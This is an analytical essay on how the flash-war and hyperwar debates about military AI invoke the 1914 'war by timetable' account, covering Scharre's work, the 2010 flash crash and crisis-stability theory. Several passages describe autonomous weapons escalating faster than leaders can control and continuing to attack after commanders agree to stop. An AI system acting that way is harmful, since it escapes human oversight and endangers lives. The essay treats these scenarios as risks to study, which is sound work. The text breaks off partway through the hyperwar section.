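# How arguments about flash war and hyperwar use the outbreak of war in 1914

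## The July crisis and the claim that railway timetables caused the war

The July crisis was the diplomatic crisis that began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb gunman killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. It ended on 4 August, when Britain entered the First World War. Historians have argued about the causes ever since, and one explanation has lasted longer outside academic history than within it. On this view, Europe's general staffs had planned the movement of their armies by rail so tightly that, once the first state began moving its army, governments could no longer stop and ended up in a war none of them had wanted. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor named this account "war by timetable".

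Writers on military artificial intelligence (AI) now draw opposite lessons from that account. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre warns of a flash war, a conflict that autonomous systems start or escalate faster than people can control, much like a stock market flash crash. Others cite 1914 as a reason for armies to adopt AI faster, to prepare for hyperwar. The retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain use that term for war in which machines make almost all decisions in the cycle from observation to action. Both arguments rest on the belief that events in 1914 moved too fast for people to control. Whether they did depends on what happened during the crisis, which lasted five weeks, longer than people usually remember.

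### Thirty-seven days

In 1914 Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. Italy was nominally an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary, while Britain had an understanding with France and Russia but had made no firm promise to fight. Serbia, outside both alliances, had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and many officials in Vienna thought that Serbian nationalism would break up their multi-ethnic empire. The day after the assassination, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded war on Serbia. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know what Germany would do, since Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavs and might fight.

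As the historian Annika Mombauer recounts in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, an Austro-Hungarian envoy, Count Hoyos, reached Berlin on 5 July, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Austria-Hungary full support against Serbia, even if this led to war with Russia. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise, which historians call the blank cheque, on 6 July. On 7 July all the ministers meeting in Vienna except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, agreed to present Serbia with demands so severe that it would almost certainly refuse them.

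They then waited, because many soldiers were at home on harvest leave, and recalling them would have put the harvest at risk and revealed the plan. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, was also about to visit St Petersburg, and Vienna preferred to wait until he was sailing home and could no longer agree a joint reply with the Tsar in person. Meanwhile, the German and Austro-Hungarian governments sent leading figures on holiday to appear calm.

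Austria-Hungary's minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July, 25 days into the 37-day crisis. Letters, council meetings and the harvest had set the pace of decisions until then, and much of the delay was deliberate. Railway timetables could therefore have forced leaders into war only in the last twelve days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands |
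| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost all of them; Austria-Hungary's minister leaves Belgrade anyway |
| 26 July | Russia puts its "period preparatory to war" into force |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns bombard Belgrade; Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization; Germany proclaims a "threatening danger of war" and gives Russia twelve hours to demobilize |
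| 1 August | Germany orders mobilization and declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | German mobilization formally begins; German troops enter Luxembourg |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Accounts of the crisis often fail to distinguish the three Russian entries, but arguments about who moved first depend on the differences between them. David Stevenson's *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (2016) explains that the period preparatory to war was a scheme for speeding up a later mobilization. German intelligence detected it when Russia put it into effect. Partial mobilization called up reservists in the districts that would supply forces for a war against Austria-Hungary. General mobilization extended the call-up to the whole army, including the forces that would face Germany. The order for general mobilization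 went out on 30 July, but some chronologies date it to 31 July, when the call-up began.

Germany ordered general mobilization two days after Russia did. The Kaiser's decree, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, is only a few lines long. It names 2 August as the first day of mobilization and puts the army and navy on a war footing "in accordance with the mobilization plans," which already contained everything else.

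### Moving an army by rail

In 1914, mobilization meant calling up reservists, forming them into units and moving them, mostly by rail, to where they would fight. The continental powers depended on it because they kept only part of their strength in uniform in peacetime. Germany had about 880,000 men on active service in 1914, including sailors and colonial troops. Its older trained reserves brought the total to 2.147 million, according to the historian Holger Herwig's *The Marne, 1914* (2009).

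The German railways moved the army in two stages. In the first, trains took reservists to collect weapons and equipment, and then to their units. *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, a day-by-day account of the German deployment, puts the number of these journeys in the military timetable at 20,800, with the heaviest traffic between the third and fifth days of mobilization. Ordinary civilian trains stopped running on the third day. In the second stage, from the evening of the fifth day until the fourteenth, trains carried the completed units to assembly areas near the frontier. Herwig's figures for this stage are roughly 11,000 trains, 2.1 million men and 600,000 horses in 312 hours, or thirteen days.

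At war strength, a German army corps had about 40,000 men, 14,000 horses and 2,400 wagons, and on the march it took up fifty kilometres of road. Moving it by rail required 6,010 railway cars in about 140 trains. At the usual rate of 20 trains a day, the whole corps took a week to arrive. The trains averaged thirty kilometres an hour. Some troops from Pomerania and Silesia, in eastern Germany, spent up to four days travelling to the western frontier, and many units then had to walk another fifty kilometres or more. Planners had worked for two decades to cut minutes from this exact schedule, but the whole process still took two weeks.

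Paul Ham's *War by train timetable* (2026) reports Stevenson's figures of 10,000 trains for the French mobilization and 1,000 for the British. All the powers had been building railways, and the length of track in Europe rose from 105,000 kilometres in 1870 to 290,000 in 1914. Between 1870 and 1913, France went from four lines running to the German border to sixteen, while Germany went from nine to thirteen. Austria-Hungary had to transport around one and a half million men and 200,000 tonnes of supplies. Austria-Forum reports that after Conrad moved the deployment zones in Galicia, the province facing Russia, further to the rear, the railway office had to find new stations for unloading. Some of the smaller stations had platforms too short for the standard military train of fifty carriages, so the trains had to shunt back and forth.

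The German war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Russia had thirteen railway lines to its western borderlands, compared with thirty-two on the German and Austro-Hungarian side, and it needed a month or more to mobilize and concentrate its troops, at least twice as long as its opponents, according to 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014).

### Why the German plan began in Belgium

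Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, with fewer men than they had together. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891 to 1905, proposed sending almost the whole army west to defeat France in about forty days, while Russia was still assembling its forces. The railways would then carry the army east to meet the Russians. A direct attack on France would run into a belt of 166 forts that the French had built between Verdun and Belfort after their defeat in 1871, so Schlieffen planned to send the main force around them, through the neutral Low Countries.

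His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the idea but left out the Netherlands. Moltke feared a British naval blockade and wanted neutral Dutch ports to remain "the last windpipe" through which Germany could import food and raw materials. As a result, the 600,000 men of the two northernmost armies had to pass through a gap about twenty kilometres wide between Dutch territory and the Ardennes forest. The Belgian fortress of Liège, with twelve forts and some 400 guns, stood in the gap. If it held out, the armies arriving by rail behind it would have nowhere to go. Moltke planned to seize it by surprise on the fourth or fifth day of mobilization, long before most of the army had reached the frontier. Another division had to take Luxembourg before dawn on the first day, because the deployment relied on its railway connections.

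Mobilization therefore meant something different in Germany than elsewhere, because the German timetable included attacks on two neutral countries within the first week. Germany also had no alternative plan, since in 1913 the general staff had stopped preparing one for sending the main force east. Russian leaders, by contrast, insisted that their mobilization did not make war unavoidable, since their armies could assemble and wait. The French government pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border so that no patrol could start a war by accident.

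Civilian leaders knew more about some parts of the German war plan than others. In December 1912, Moltke told the chancellor and the war minister in writing that an offensive against France would mean violating Belgian neutrality. But the general staff kept the planned surprise attack on Liège secret even from the Kaiser.

Faster Russian mobilization was also undermining the plan. Russia reorganized its army in 1910 to mobilize faster, and in December 1913 it concluded a railway agreement with France that, by Stevenson's account, would let it move its mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, and a pre-emptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack. German planners had reason to think about both, since they feared acting some days too late in a crisis and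 fighting some years too late, after the arms race had turned against them. The timetable account is mainly about the fear of acting days too late in a crisis.

### How the timetable account took shape

The idea is older than the books that made it famous. NWWFA's *The July crisis* quotes David Lloyd George, who sat in the British cabinet in 1914 and later became prime minister, as saying in 1936 that the powers' military arrangements had "cut short the negotiations". This was an attractive view for someone who had been in government at the time, because it left no one with much of the blame. Three writers in the 1960s did most to form the version that most people know.

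Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), a popular history of the war's first month, describes the outbreak briefly. In her account, general staffs, "goaded by their relentless timetables", pound the table for the signal to move before the enemy gains an hour, while heads of state try to back away and military schedules drag them forward. Once someone had pushed the mobilization button, she writes, the machinery for moving two million men began turning "automatically", on a schedule that fixed even the number of train axles that would cross a given bridge in a given time.

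Tuchman described more deliberate aims than her book's reputation suggests. She wrote that Austria-Hungary had decided to use the assassination to absorb Serbia, and that the Kaiser wanted the rewards of war without the fighting. Readers took away a simpler lesson, which Robert K. Massie summed up in a foreword to a later edition as one of foolish monarchs, diplomats and generals who "blundered into a war nobody wanted".

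The book came out at the end of January 1962, and President John F. Kennedy read it. He gave a copy to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and remarked that statesmen of their own day must somehow avoid the pitfalls that had led to August 1914. Nine months after publication, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017) that the July crisis haunted Kennedy during those days. From then on, people used the story of 1914 to discuss nuclear weapons as well as railways.

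The economist Thomas Schelling turned that story into theory in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes his chapter on "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm" at length. Schelling described railways and army reserves as two pieces of machinery that meshed into a single mechanism of mobilization. Once in motion it was hard to stop, and he added: "Worse: it was dangerous to stop." He gave two reasons. A pause would have thrown the whole schedule into confusion, like a halt at Grand Central Station in the rush hour, and left the army that paused less ready than its enemy. Also, a country took the same steps to prepare its defence as it would to launch an attack, so a neighbour could not tell which it was seeing.

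Schelling's main illustration was Russia's choice between full and partial mobilization in the last days of July. Full mobilization was a sensible precaution against Germany, but it would also threaten Germany and might provoke it to mobilize too. Partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone, would avoid that threat but leave Russia exposed if Germany attacked, because, on Schelling's account, the army could not convert a partial mobilization into a full one.

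Schelling thought this danger came from how technology, geography and military organization combined, and that it was not bound to arise whenever states armed. He imagined the same powers as islands, each separated from its most worrying enemy by a hundred miles of rough sea. The weapons of 1914 would then have favored the side that stayed at home and sank the invader's troopships, and no one would have gained by hurrying.

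From this he distinguished how strong a military force is from how stable it makes a confrontation. Stability, in Schelling's sense, includes "the safety in waiting". Later writers speak of crisis stability, the condition in which a crisis gives neither side a reason to strike first and is unlikely to escalate by accident. A large force can provide little of this stability. Bombers parked close together on a few airfields are powerful if they take off first and worthless if they do not, so their owner has reason to be jumpy, and so does an opponent who knows this.

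The same chapter extended the argument from railways to bombers and missiles. If bombers take off on a warning, they should fly towards their targets, since in a real war they would have no fuel to waste on circling. If their commanders then recall them, they return short of fuel, with tired crews, and for a while are less ready than if they had never left. A missile that needs fuelling and cannot stay fuelled for long presents the same problem. In each case, once the weapons are ready, leaders have a limited time in which to attack or accept a period of weakness. Schelling wrote that such procedures may "coerce decisions", as he believed railway mobilization had done. Any comparison of 1914 with a later technology relies on some version of this extension beyond railways.

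Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) gave the claim its standard label. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues still use the phrase in *New Light on 1914?* (2017) when they ask whether military pressures overwhelmed the political process. In Ham's summary, Taylor claimed that railway timetables "imposed" war on the statesmen of Europe. Taylor had also written, in an illustrated history of the war, that nowhere was there "conscious determination to provoke a war". Together, the two statements present the outbreak of war as an accident of planning.

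Political scientists use the term inadvertent escalation for escalation that results from a state's deliberate acts but that the state did not intend. It differs from an accident, such as a false alarm or a weapon that goes off by itself. If Russia called up its army to make Austria-Hungary back down and found itself at war with Germany as a result, the larger war was inadvertent even though the call-up was deliberate. Gavin lists inadvertent escalation among several concepts in international relations that depend heavily on what scholars believe happened in July 1914. He was comparing cyber weapons with railways, and he warned that historians have since challenged much of the account that such comparisons rely on.

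### Five claims inside one account

Tuchman, Schelling and Taylor gave somewhat different accounts of 1914, and writers who invoke it today seldom say which one they are following. These accounts, together with Gavin's summary of the standard version, contain five separate claims. A reader can accept some and reject others, for example by holding that the plans were rigid but that governments understood the risks when they put them into effect.

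1. Moving first brought a large advantage. An army that reached the frontier before its enemy could attack an opponent who was still unloading trains, and it avoided being caught that way itself. The general term is first-move advantage: how much better off a state is if it starts a war than if its opponent does. Gavin's version makes it most acute for Germany, whose plan for a war on two fronts would fail if France and Russia gained too long a start. Two things are at issue here, what a few days were really worth and what the men in charge believed they were worth.

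2. The plans could not be altered or halted. Thousands of trains shared the same lines, and each depended on the one ahead having cleared the track. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the army could go east instead of west, Moltke answered that the result would be an "unorganized mass of armed men" without proper food and supplies. Changing the direction of a deployment and stopping it altogether are different operations, although the timetable account usually treats them as one.

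3. One state's mobilization forced the next. Russia's preparations against Austria-Hungary left Germany a choice between mobilizing and falling behind, and Germany's mobilization put France in the same position. Gavin calls such plans interlocking. This claim leans on the one about moving first, because a state loses little by waiting if a head start is worth little.

4. Leaders lost control to the plans. This is Tuchman's picture of heads of state trying to back away while the schedules pull them on. It goes further than saying that the plans were rigid. A rigid plan still needs someone to order its start, and the claim is that by the last days of July ministers and monarchs no longer had a real choice about giving that order, or about what followed from it. Herwig is among the historians who deny this.

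5. No government wanted the general war. The word "general" carries the weight, since Vienna plainly wanted a war with Serbia and had spent most of July arranging one. The claim is that neither Austria-Hungary nor anyone else wanted a war among all the great powers. It concerns intentions, and no amount of evidence about trains can settle it. Wanting a war, moreover, is not the only alternative to stumbling into one: a government may prefer peace and still knowingly accept a high risk of war to get what it is after.

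## Scharre's warning of a flash war

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest account of the flash war, chiefly in chapter 13, on automated stock trading, and chapter 18, on stability between hostile states. Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He is now director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

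Once activated, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human approval. More than thirty countries already had weapons that could work this way when the book came out. They used them to defend ships and bases against rockets and missiles that arrive too quickly for a crew to respond, and people supervised the weapons and could intervene. Scharre worries about what happens if machine control spreads from these narrow tasks to whole forces on both sides of a tense border.

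Scharre argues that rivals hand more decisions to machines because each fears being the slower side. Their systems then react to each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand, and faster than anyone in charge can follow. No higher authority can stop the exchange.

### An arms race in speed

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if rivals "go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, even if they decide badly. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) treats this pressure to keep up as a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. If one navy lets its ships return fire automatically, a rival that still requires an officer's approval for every shot is slower and has a reason to drop the requirement. Once it does, neither navy is ahead and both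 have less control over their ships.

Scharre denies that states are in an AI arms race in the ordinary sense. Political scientists usually reserve that term for abnormal growth in military spending, and one common definition sets the threshold at about 10 per cent a year. The American military spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In an interview with the Carnegie Council about four years later, Scharre put the share at around 1 per cent and called it minimal. His "arms race in speed" is closer to the biological sense of the term, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains a lasting lead.

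This first step is less certain than Work's question suggests. The question rests on the assumption that fast, bad decisions beat slow, good ones, which will be true in some kinds of fighting and false in others. Commanders also want weapons that do what they intend. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, that senior American officers strongly prefer to keep people in control, but that what works on the battlefield will ultimately decide the matter. If so, the pressure to automate will be strongest where speed clearly wins, as in missile defence.

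The second step is that armed forces cannot test their systems as thoroughly as companies can. A company that builds self-driving cars can test them on the roads where they will operate. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Waymo, which had driven more than ten million miles on public roads and was simulating another ten million every day. Armed forces have very little data from real wars. They also cannot rehearse against the enemy's software, which the enemy keeps secret, and the enemy will try to exploit any weakness in their own software.

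Even very simple programs can surprise their owners when they interact. Scharre describes two booksellers on Amazon that used software to price the same book, a work on the genetics of flies. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because the second seller did not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.27 a day. The prices doubled roughly every three days, and the book reached $23,698,655.93 before someone noticed.

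The military version requires linked weapons. Heather Roff, who researches the ethics of new military technology, told Scharre that she worried less about a single malfunctioning robot than about networks of robots. She imagined autonomous patrols on both sides of the border between India and Pakistan, each permitted to escalate in self-defence and connected to other systems. One shot could then set off responses well beyond where it was fired.

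### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre took the name "flash war" and his main evidence from stock markets, where traders had already been through an arms race in speed. High-frequency trading firms buy and sell in microseconds, or millionths of a second. A blink lasts at least 100,000 microseconds. Some firms paid to move their computers a few feet closer to the exchange's machines. No person can approve trades at that pace, so the firms let their programs decide.

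Scharre's account of the crash begins at 2.32 p.m. New York time, when the fund manager Waddell & Reed started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single trader had tried to sell that many in a day only twice in the previous year. To avoid swamping the market, the firm used a program that sold the contracts in small portions, at a rate equal to 9 per cent of all E-mini trading in the preceding minute. The firm set no price limit and no minimum time for completing the sale.

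In a calm market, heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. That afternoon investors were already nervous about a debt crisis in Europe, and buyers were scarce. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another, and every resale counted as more trading. The selling program therefore sped up, which gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to sell. In one 14-second period they passed 27,000 contracts among themselves. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes, and a sale that would normally have taken hours was over in about twenty minutes.

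The fall spread from E-minis to shares. By 2.45 the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 10 per cent. At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and by three o'clock the sharp drop was over. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at absurd prices, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. After the markets closed, the exchanges and a financial regulator cancelled the trades that were clearly mistaken.

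Investigators have never settled on a single cause of the crash. A London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market that day with large orders that he cancelled before anyone could accept them, though Scharre doubts that this explains the crash. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton extend Scharre's argument in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They point out that human investors who saw prices falling sold their holdings, which pushed prices down further. Human involvement does not slow an escalation if people react to the same alarming signals as the machines.

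A second trading accident, in 2012, shows how much damage one faulty system can do before its owners can stop it. Knight Capital, a firm that handled 17 per cent of trading on the two main American exchanges, switched on new software that did not register when its orders had gone through, so it kept resending them. The firm had not built in a way to turn the software off. In 45 minutes it made four million trades and lost $460 million, more than the firm's total assets. The damage stayed largely within Knight. Scharre models a flash war on the 2010 flash crash instead, because in that crash many firms' programs, most of them working as designed, together brought down a whole market.

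### Circuit breakers and the missing referee

Regulators have tried to limit the damage from flash crashes rather than abolish them. They use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. American exchanges first introduced them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost 22 per cent in a day. Under the rules that Scharre describes, all trading pauses if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close, and stops for the day if it falls 20 per cent. Since 2012 each share has also had its own breaker. The exchange sets a permitted band around the share's average price over the past five minutes, and if the price stays outside the band for more than fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. On one day in August 2015 these breakers tripped more than 1,200 times.

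Circuit breakers work in markets because of features that a battlefield lacks. An exchange can stop every trader at the same moment, so nobody loses by pausing while a competitor carries on. Everyone can see and agree on the price. The authorities can also cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. Scharre drew the contrast briefly in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), and Scharre's 2019 paper concludes that because war has no referee to call time out, states will have to build circuit breakers into their own systems.

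A state that builds a breaker into its military AI when others do not risks having its forces stop while the enemy's continue. Brown, Gould and Hamilton therefore propose a treaty in which states would agree on a measure of escalation, based on such things as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapon in use. Each state would build a breaker tied to that measure into all its military AI. If fighting grew too quickly, offensive operations on every side would pause or scale back, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

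They concede that combat has no central body to trip the breaker, and that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying below the threshold. The proposal also depends on states cooperating when they trust each other least. A government that suspected its enemy of disabling the breaker would have a strong reason to disable its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a more modest measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. States would use it to share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. This could make each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it could not halt an exchange already under way.

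### How fast a war could actually go

Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, called trading a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation, but he did not expect a flash war. He told Scharre that even a hypersonic weapon takes about twenty minutes to fly 700 miles. Ships, aircraft and missiles have to cross physical distances, which in theory gives people time to react. Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where damage can occur in milliseconds.

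Scharre now says much the same. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated that a missile exchange between two heavily automated forces might last several hours, perhaps ten, and that even a very fast ground invasion would take days. He expects more drones with gradually increasing autonomy over the next five to ten years, along with some isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms might follow in fifteen to twenty years. Something like a battlefield singularity, the Chinese military term for the point when combat outpaces human decision-making, could be thirty or forty years away. Cyberspace is again the exception because software doesn't have to move anything physical, and Scharre thinks attackers and defenders there will have to hand control to machines much sooner.

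On these estimates, a government has time to learn that a ten-hour missile exchange has begun, and perhaps to telephone the other side, but not to approve each of the thousands of choices that machines make within those hours. Scharre compares the people in charge to a sports coach, who can change the general instructions from the sidelines but cannot direct each move. Outside cyberspace, the warning is mainly about leaders who can still give orders but understand events too late for the orders to help. This claim is weaker than the comparison with microsecond trading suggests, but easier to believe.

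Drone incidents provide only limited support for the warning. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan then said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war. But when Israel, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey did shoot down intruding drones, no larger conflict followed. Scharre suggests that this was because nobody seriously disputed whose airspace it was. He may be right, but people also decided how to respond in each case, so the incidents are weak evidence of what two automated forces would do.

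### Speed, judgment and recall in a crisis

Chapter 18 of *Army of None* moves from trading to the theory of nuclear stability. It starts with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who wants to separate the effects of autonomy from the effects of robots in general. A drone can be fast whether or not a person picks its targets, so to find out what autonomy adds, one has to compare an autonomous weapon with one that has the same range, speed and explosive power but needs a person to approve each target.

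Based on this comparison, Scharre judges the effect of speed on crisis stability to be "decidedly negative". Autonomous weapons would quicken the pace of battle and leave leaders less time to think. Even if every system worked perfectly, events could move faster than governments could decide how to respond. The danger would begin before the first deliberate attack, while two states were moving forces to show resolve and trying to avoid war.

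Scharre thinks some automation could give people more time to decide, such as systems that find and identify targets but leave the decision to attack to humans. He also sees some logic in Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand". By the accounts he gives, officers could activate it in a crisis, and its sensors would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the system detected one and had lost contact with the general staff, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a deep bunker. Soviet leaders who trusted it had no need to rush to launch, because a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. But if the sensors were wrong, the system could have started a nuclear war.

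Scharre returns most often to the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning bunker outside Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar operators told him they could see nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

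In 2018 Scharre wrote that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. That is truer of older software than of today's language models, which can reason about why an attacker would send only five missiles. When the interviewer for 80,000 Hours raised this, Scharre conceded that such a system might reach Petrov's conclusion but asked how reliably it would do so. Nobody has records of real nuclear surprise attacks to train or test it on. He suggested using AI instead to make the best case that an alarm is false and to list what the officers on duty should check.

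Scharre uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 for a different argument, about decisions leaders make in advance. President Kennedy's advisers agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack. When a missile brought one down on 27 October, the advisers changed their minds because the shootdown might have been a mistake. For Scharre, this illustrates projection bias, people's tendency to misjudge what they will want in a situation they have not yet faced. If the advisers had programmed the agreed response into a weapon, it would have carried out a decision they no longer supported.

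On the same day, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for firing. Because the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard, his consent was also required, and he reportedly refused. Scharre sees this as another case of human judgment preventing a nuclear war. But Savitsky was also exercising human judgment, and he wanted to fire. The rule requiring several officers to agree did as much to prevent a launch as any human quality that machines lack.

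Scharre admits that people cause trouble in crises by disobeying or improvising. Also in October 1962, General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, announced their raised alert level over an unencrypted radio channel without authorization. An autonomous system would have followed its instructions. Two days later, though, officers at a Californian air base test-launched a long-range missile because it was on the schedule, and nobody considered whether a test was still wise during a nuclear crisis. Scharre argues that people in a crisis sometimes need to depart from their instructions, and that software which follows instructions exactly cannot detect when this is necessary.

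The last danger is that leaders may be unable to call a weapon back. Scharre's example is the Battle of New Orleans. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty on 24 December 1814, but the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. In the meantime, the two armies fought a battle in which Britain suffered about 2,000 casualties. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its commanders could likewise keep attacking after they have agreed to stop.

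Scharre also sees an advantage in this independence. If a country's weapons need constant contact with their operators, an enemy can disable many of them at once by destroying the satellites that carry the signals, which gives it a reason to strike first. Weapons that can fight without those links remove much of that incentive. Scharre therefore calls the effect of this independence on stability mixed, since it can reduce the temptation to start a war but also make the war harder to end.

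### What Scharre takes from 1914

*Army of None* mentions the July crisis once, in chapter 13. Scharre argues there that when tensions are high, "even the tiniest incident can trigger war", and gives the murder of Franz Ferdinand, which set off "a chain of events", as an example. His next example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, in which reports of a naval battle that never took place helped bring the United States into the Vietnam War. Neither chapter 13 nor chapter 18 discusses mobilization, and the book's index has no entry for mobilization, railways or timetables. The index entry on the events leading to the First World War lists only the page about the assassination.

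Chapter 18 cites the First World War as an example of trench warfare, where machine guns favoured the defender. Most of the crises it discusses are from the Cold War. It closes with the Cuban missile crisis and Nikita Khrushchev's letter warning Kennedy against pulling the "knot of war" so tight that neither could untie it.

The assassination is a poor match for an accidental clash between machines, since Austria-Hungary's leaders had weeks to decide and used it to start a war they wanted. Slowing the machines down would do little to stop a government from using a clash in the same way.

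Thomas Schelling provides a second connection with 1914. In chapter 18, Scharre argues that speed harms crisis stability and quotes Schelling's warning about the "premium on haste", the advantage of being the first to launch a war or a quick second in retaliation. The quotation comes from *Arms and Influence*, which also contains the railway passage, but Scharre uses only the general principle and leaves out the railways.

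Schelling was writing about leaders who hurry because they expect to lose by waiting. Scharre also applies the principle to machines that act before leaders have decided anything. Either problem can arise without the other. A general with slow-moving armies may see a great advantage in attacking three days early, and two computer systems may attack each other within milliseconds even when neither side gains from going first. Evidence about the first problem, from 1914 or the Cold War, therefore does not establish the second, for which Scharre relies on the flash crash.

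Scharre's other writing draws on the same period of history for different purposes. The 2019 paper observes that policymakers were unprepared for what industry would do to warfare, and that the result was two world wars with tens of millions of dead. It covers the scale of the destruction, from machine guns to tanks and aircraft, but not how either war began. The 2021 article, parts of which come from Scharre's doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons and stability, names the naval race between Britain and Germany as a classic arms race. It also discusses poison gas, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French work on it. Both sides ended up with more suffering and no great military advantage, and Scharre thinks that competition in speed could end the same way. The article mentions 1914 only as the date by which Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

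Disproving war by timetable would therefore do very little to weaken the warning of a flash war that Scharre gives in these works. The comparison with railway mobilization comes mostly from other writers.

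## The hyperwar argument that armies must move faster

John Allen and Amir Husain expect much the same machines as Scharre does, but they worry that the United States will get them too late. They made this argument in *On Hyperwar* (2017), an article for the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. Allen had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan. Husain founded SparkCognition, a company that sells AI software, and Allen sat on its board, so both men had a commercial interest in the future they described.

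The article opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer. Hackers quietly disable the ship's sensors and defences, and a swarm of autonomous weapons then attacks faster than the sailors can react. Within minutes the ship is burning and flooding, and the captain orders the crew to abandon it. Later in the article, Allen and Husain replay the attack in May 2027 against a ship with AI defences. Software blocks the intrusion within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and warns the rest of the fleet. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset and launches the ship's own swarm with a sweep of the hand. The ship still takes three hits but survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that almost every step that needed a human decision had put the ship at risk.

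In both scenes the enemy has already decided to attack and the attack is unmistakable, so the crew never has to work out whether the other side means war, as Petrov did in 1983. The story is a good argument for automating a ship's defences, but it has little bearing on how two automated navies would behave in a crisis.

### Why the slower side is expected to lose

The argument relies on the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop. Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks* explains that the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised it to describe jet dogfights in the Korean War. A pilot observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts. A good pilot can do this in a second, while a headquarters staff may need hours or days. The advantage of being faster grows with each cycle, because by the time the slower side acts, its opponent has already changed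 the situation. Eventually, the slower commander is ordering units that no longer exist to reinforce positions the enemy has already taken.

In a hyperwar, people would give broad instructions, and machines would make the thousands of decisions needed to plan, carry out and adapt the operation. Software can be copied without limit and does not tire, so an army would never run short of decision-makers. Machines could also coordinate many sensors and weapons at once, which would let a small force overwhelm one part of a larger force before help arrived, scatter, and do the same somewhere else.

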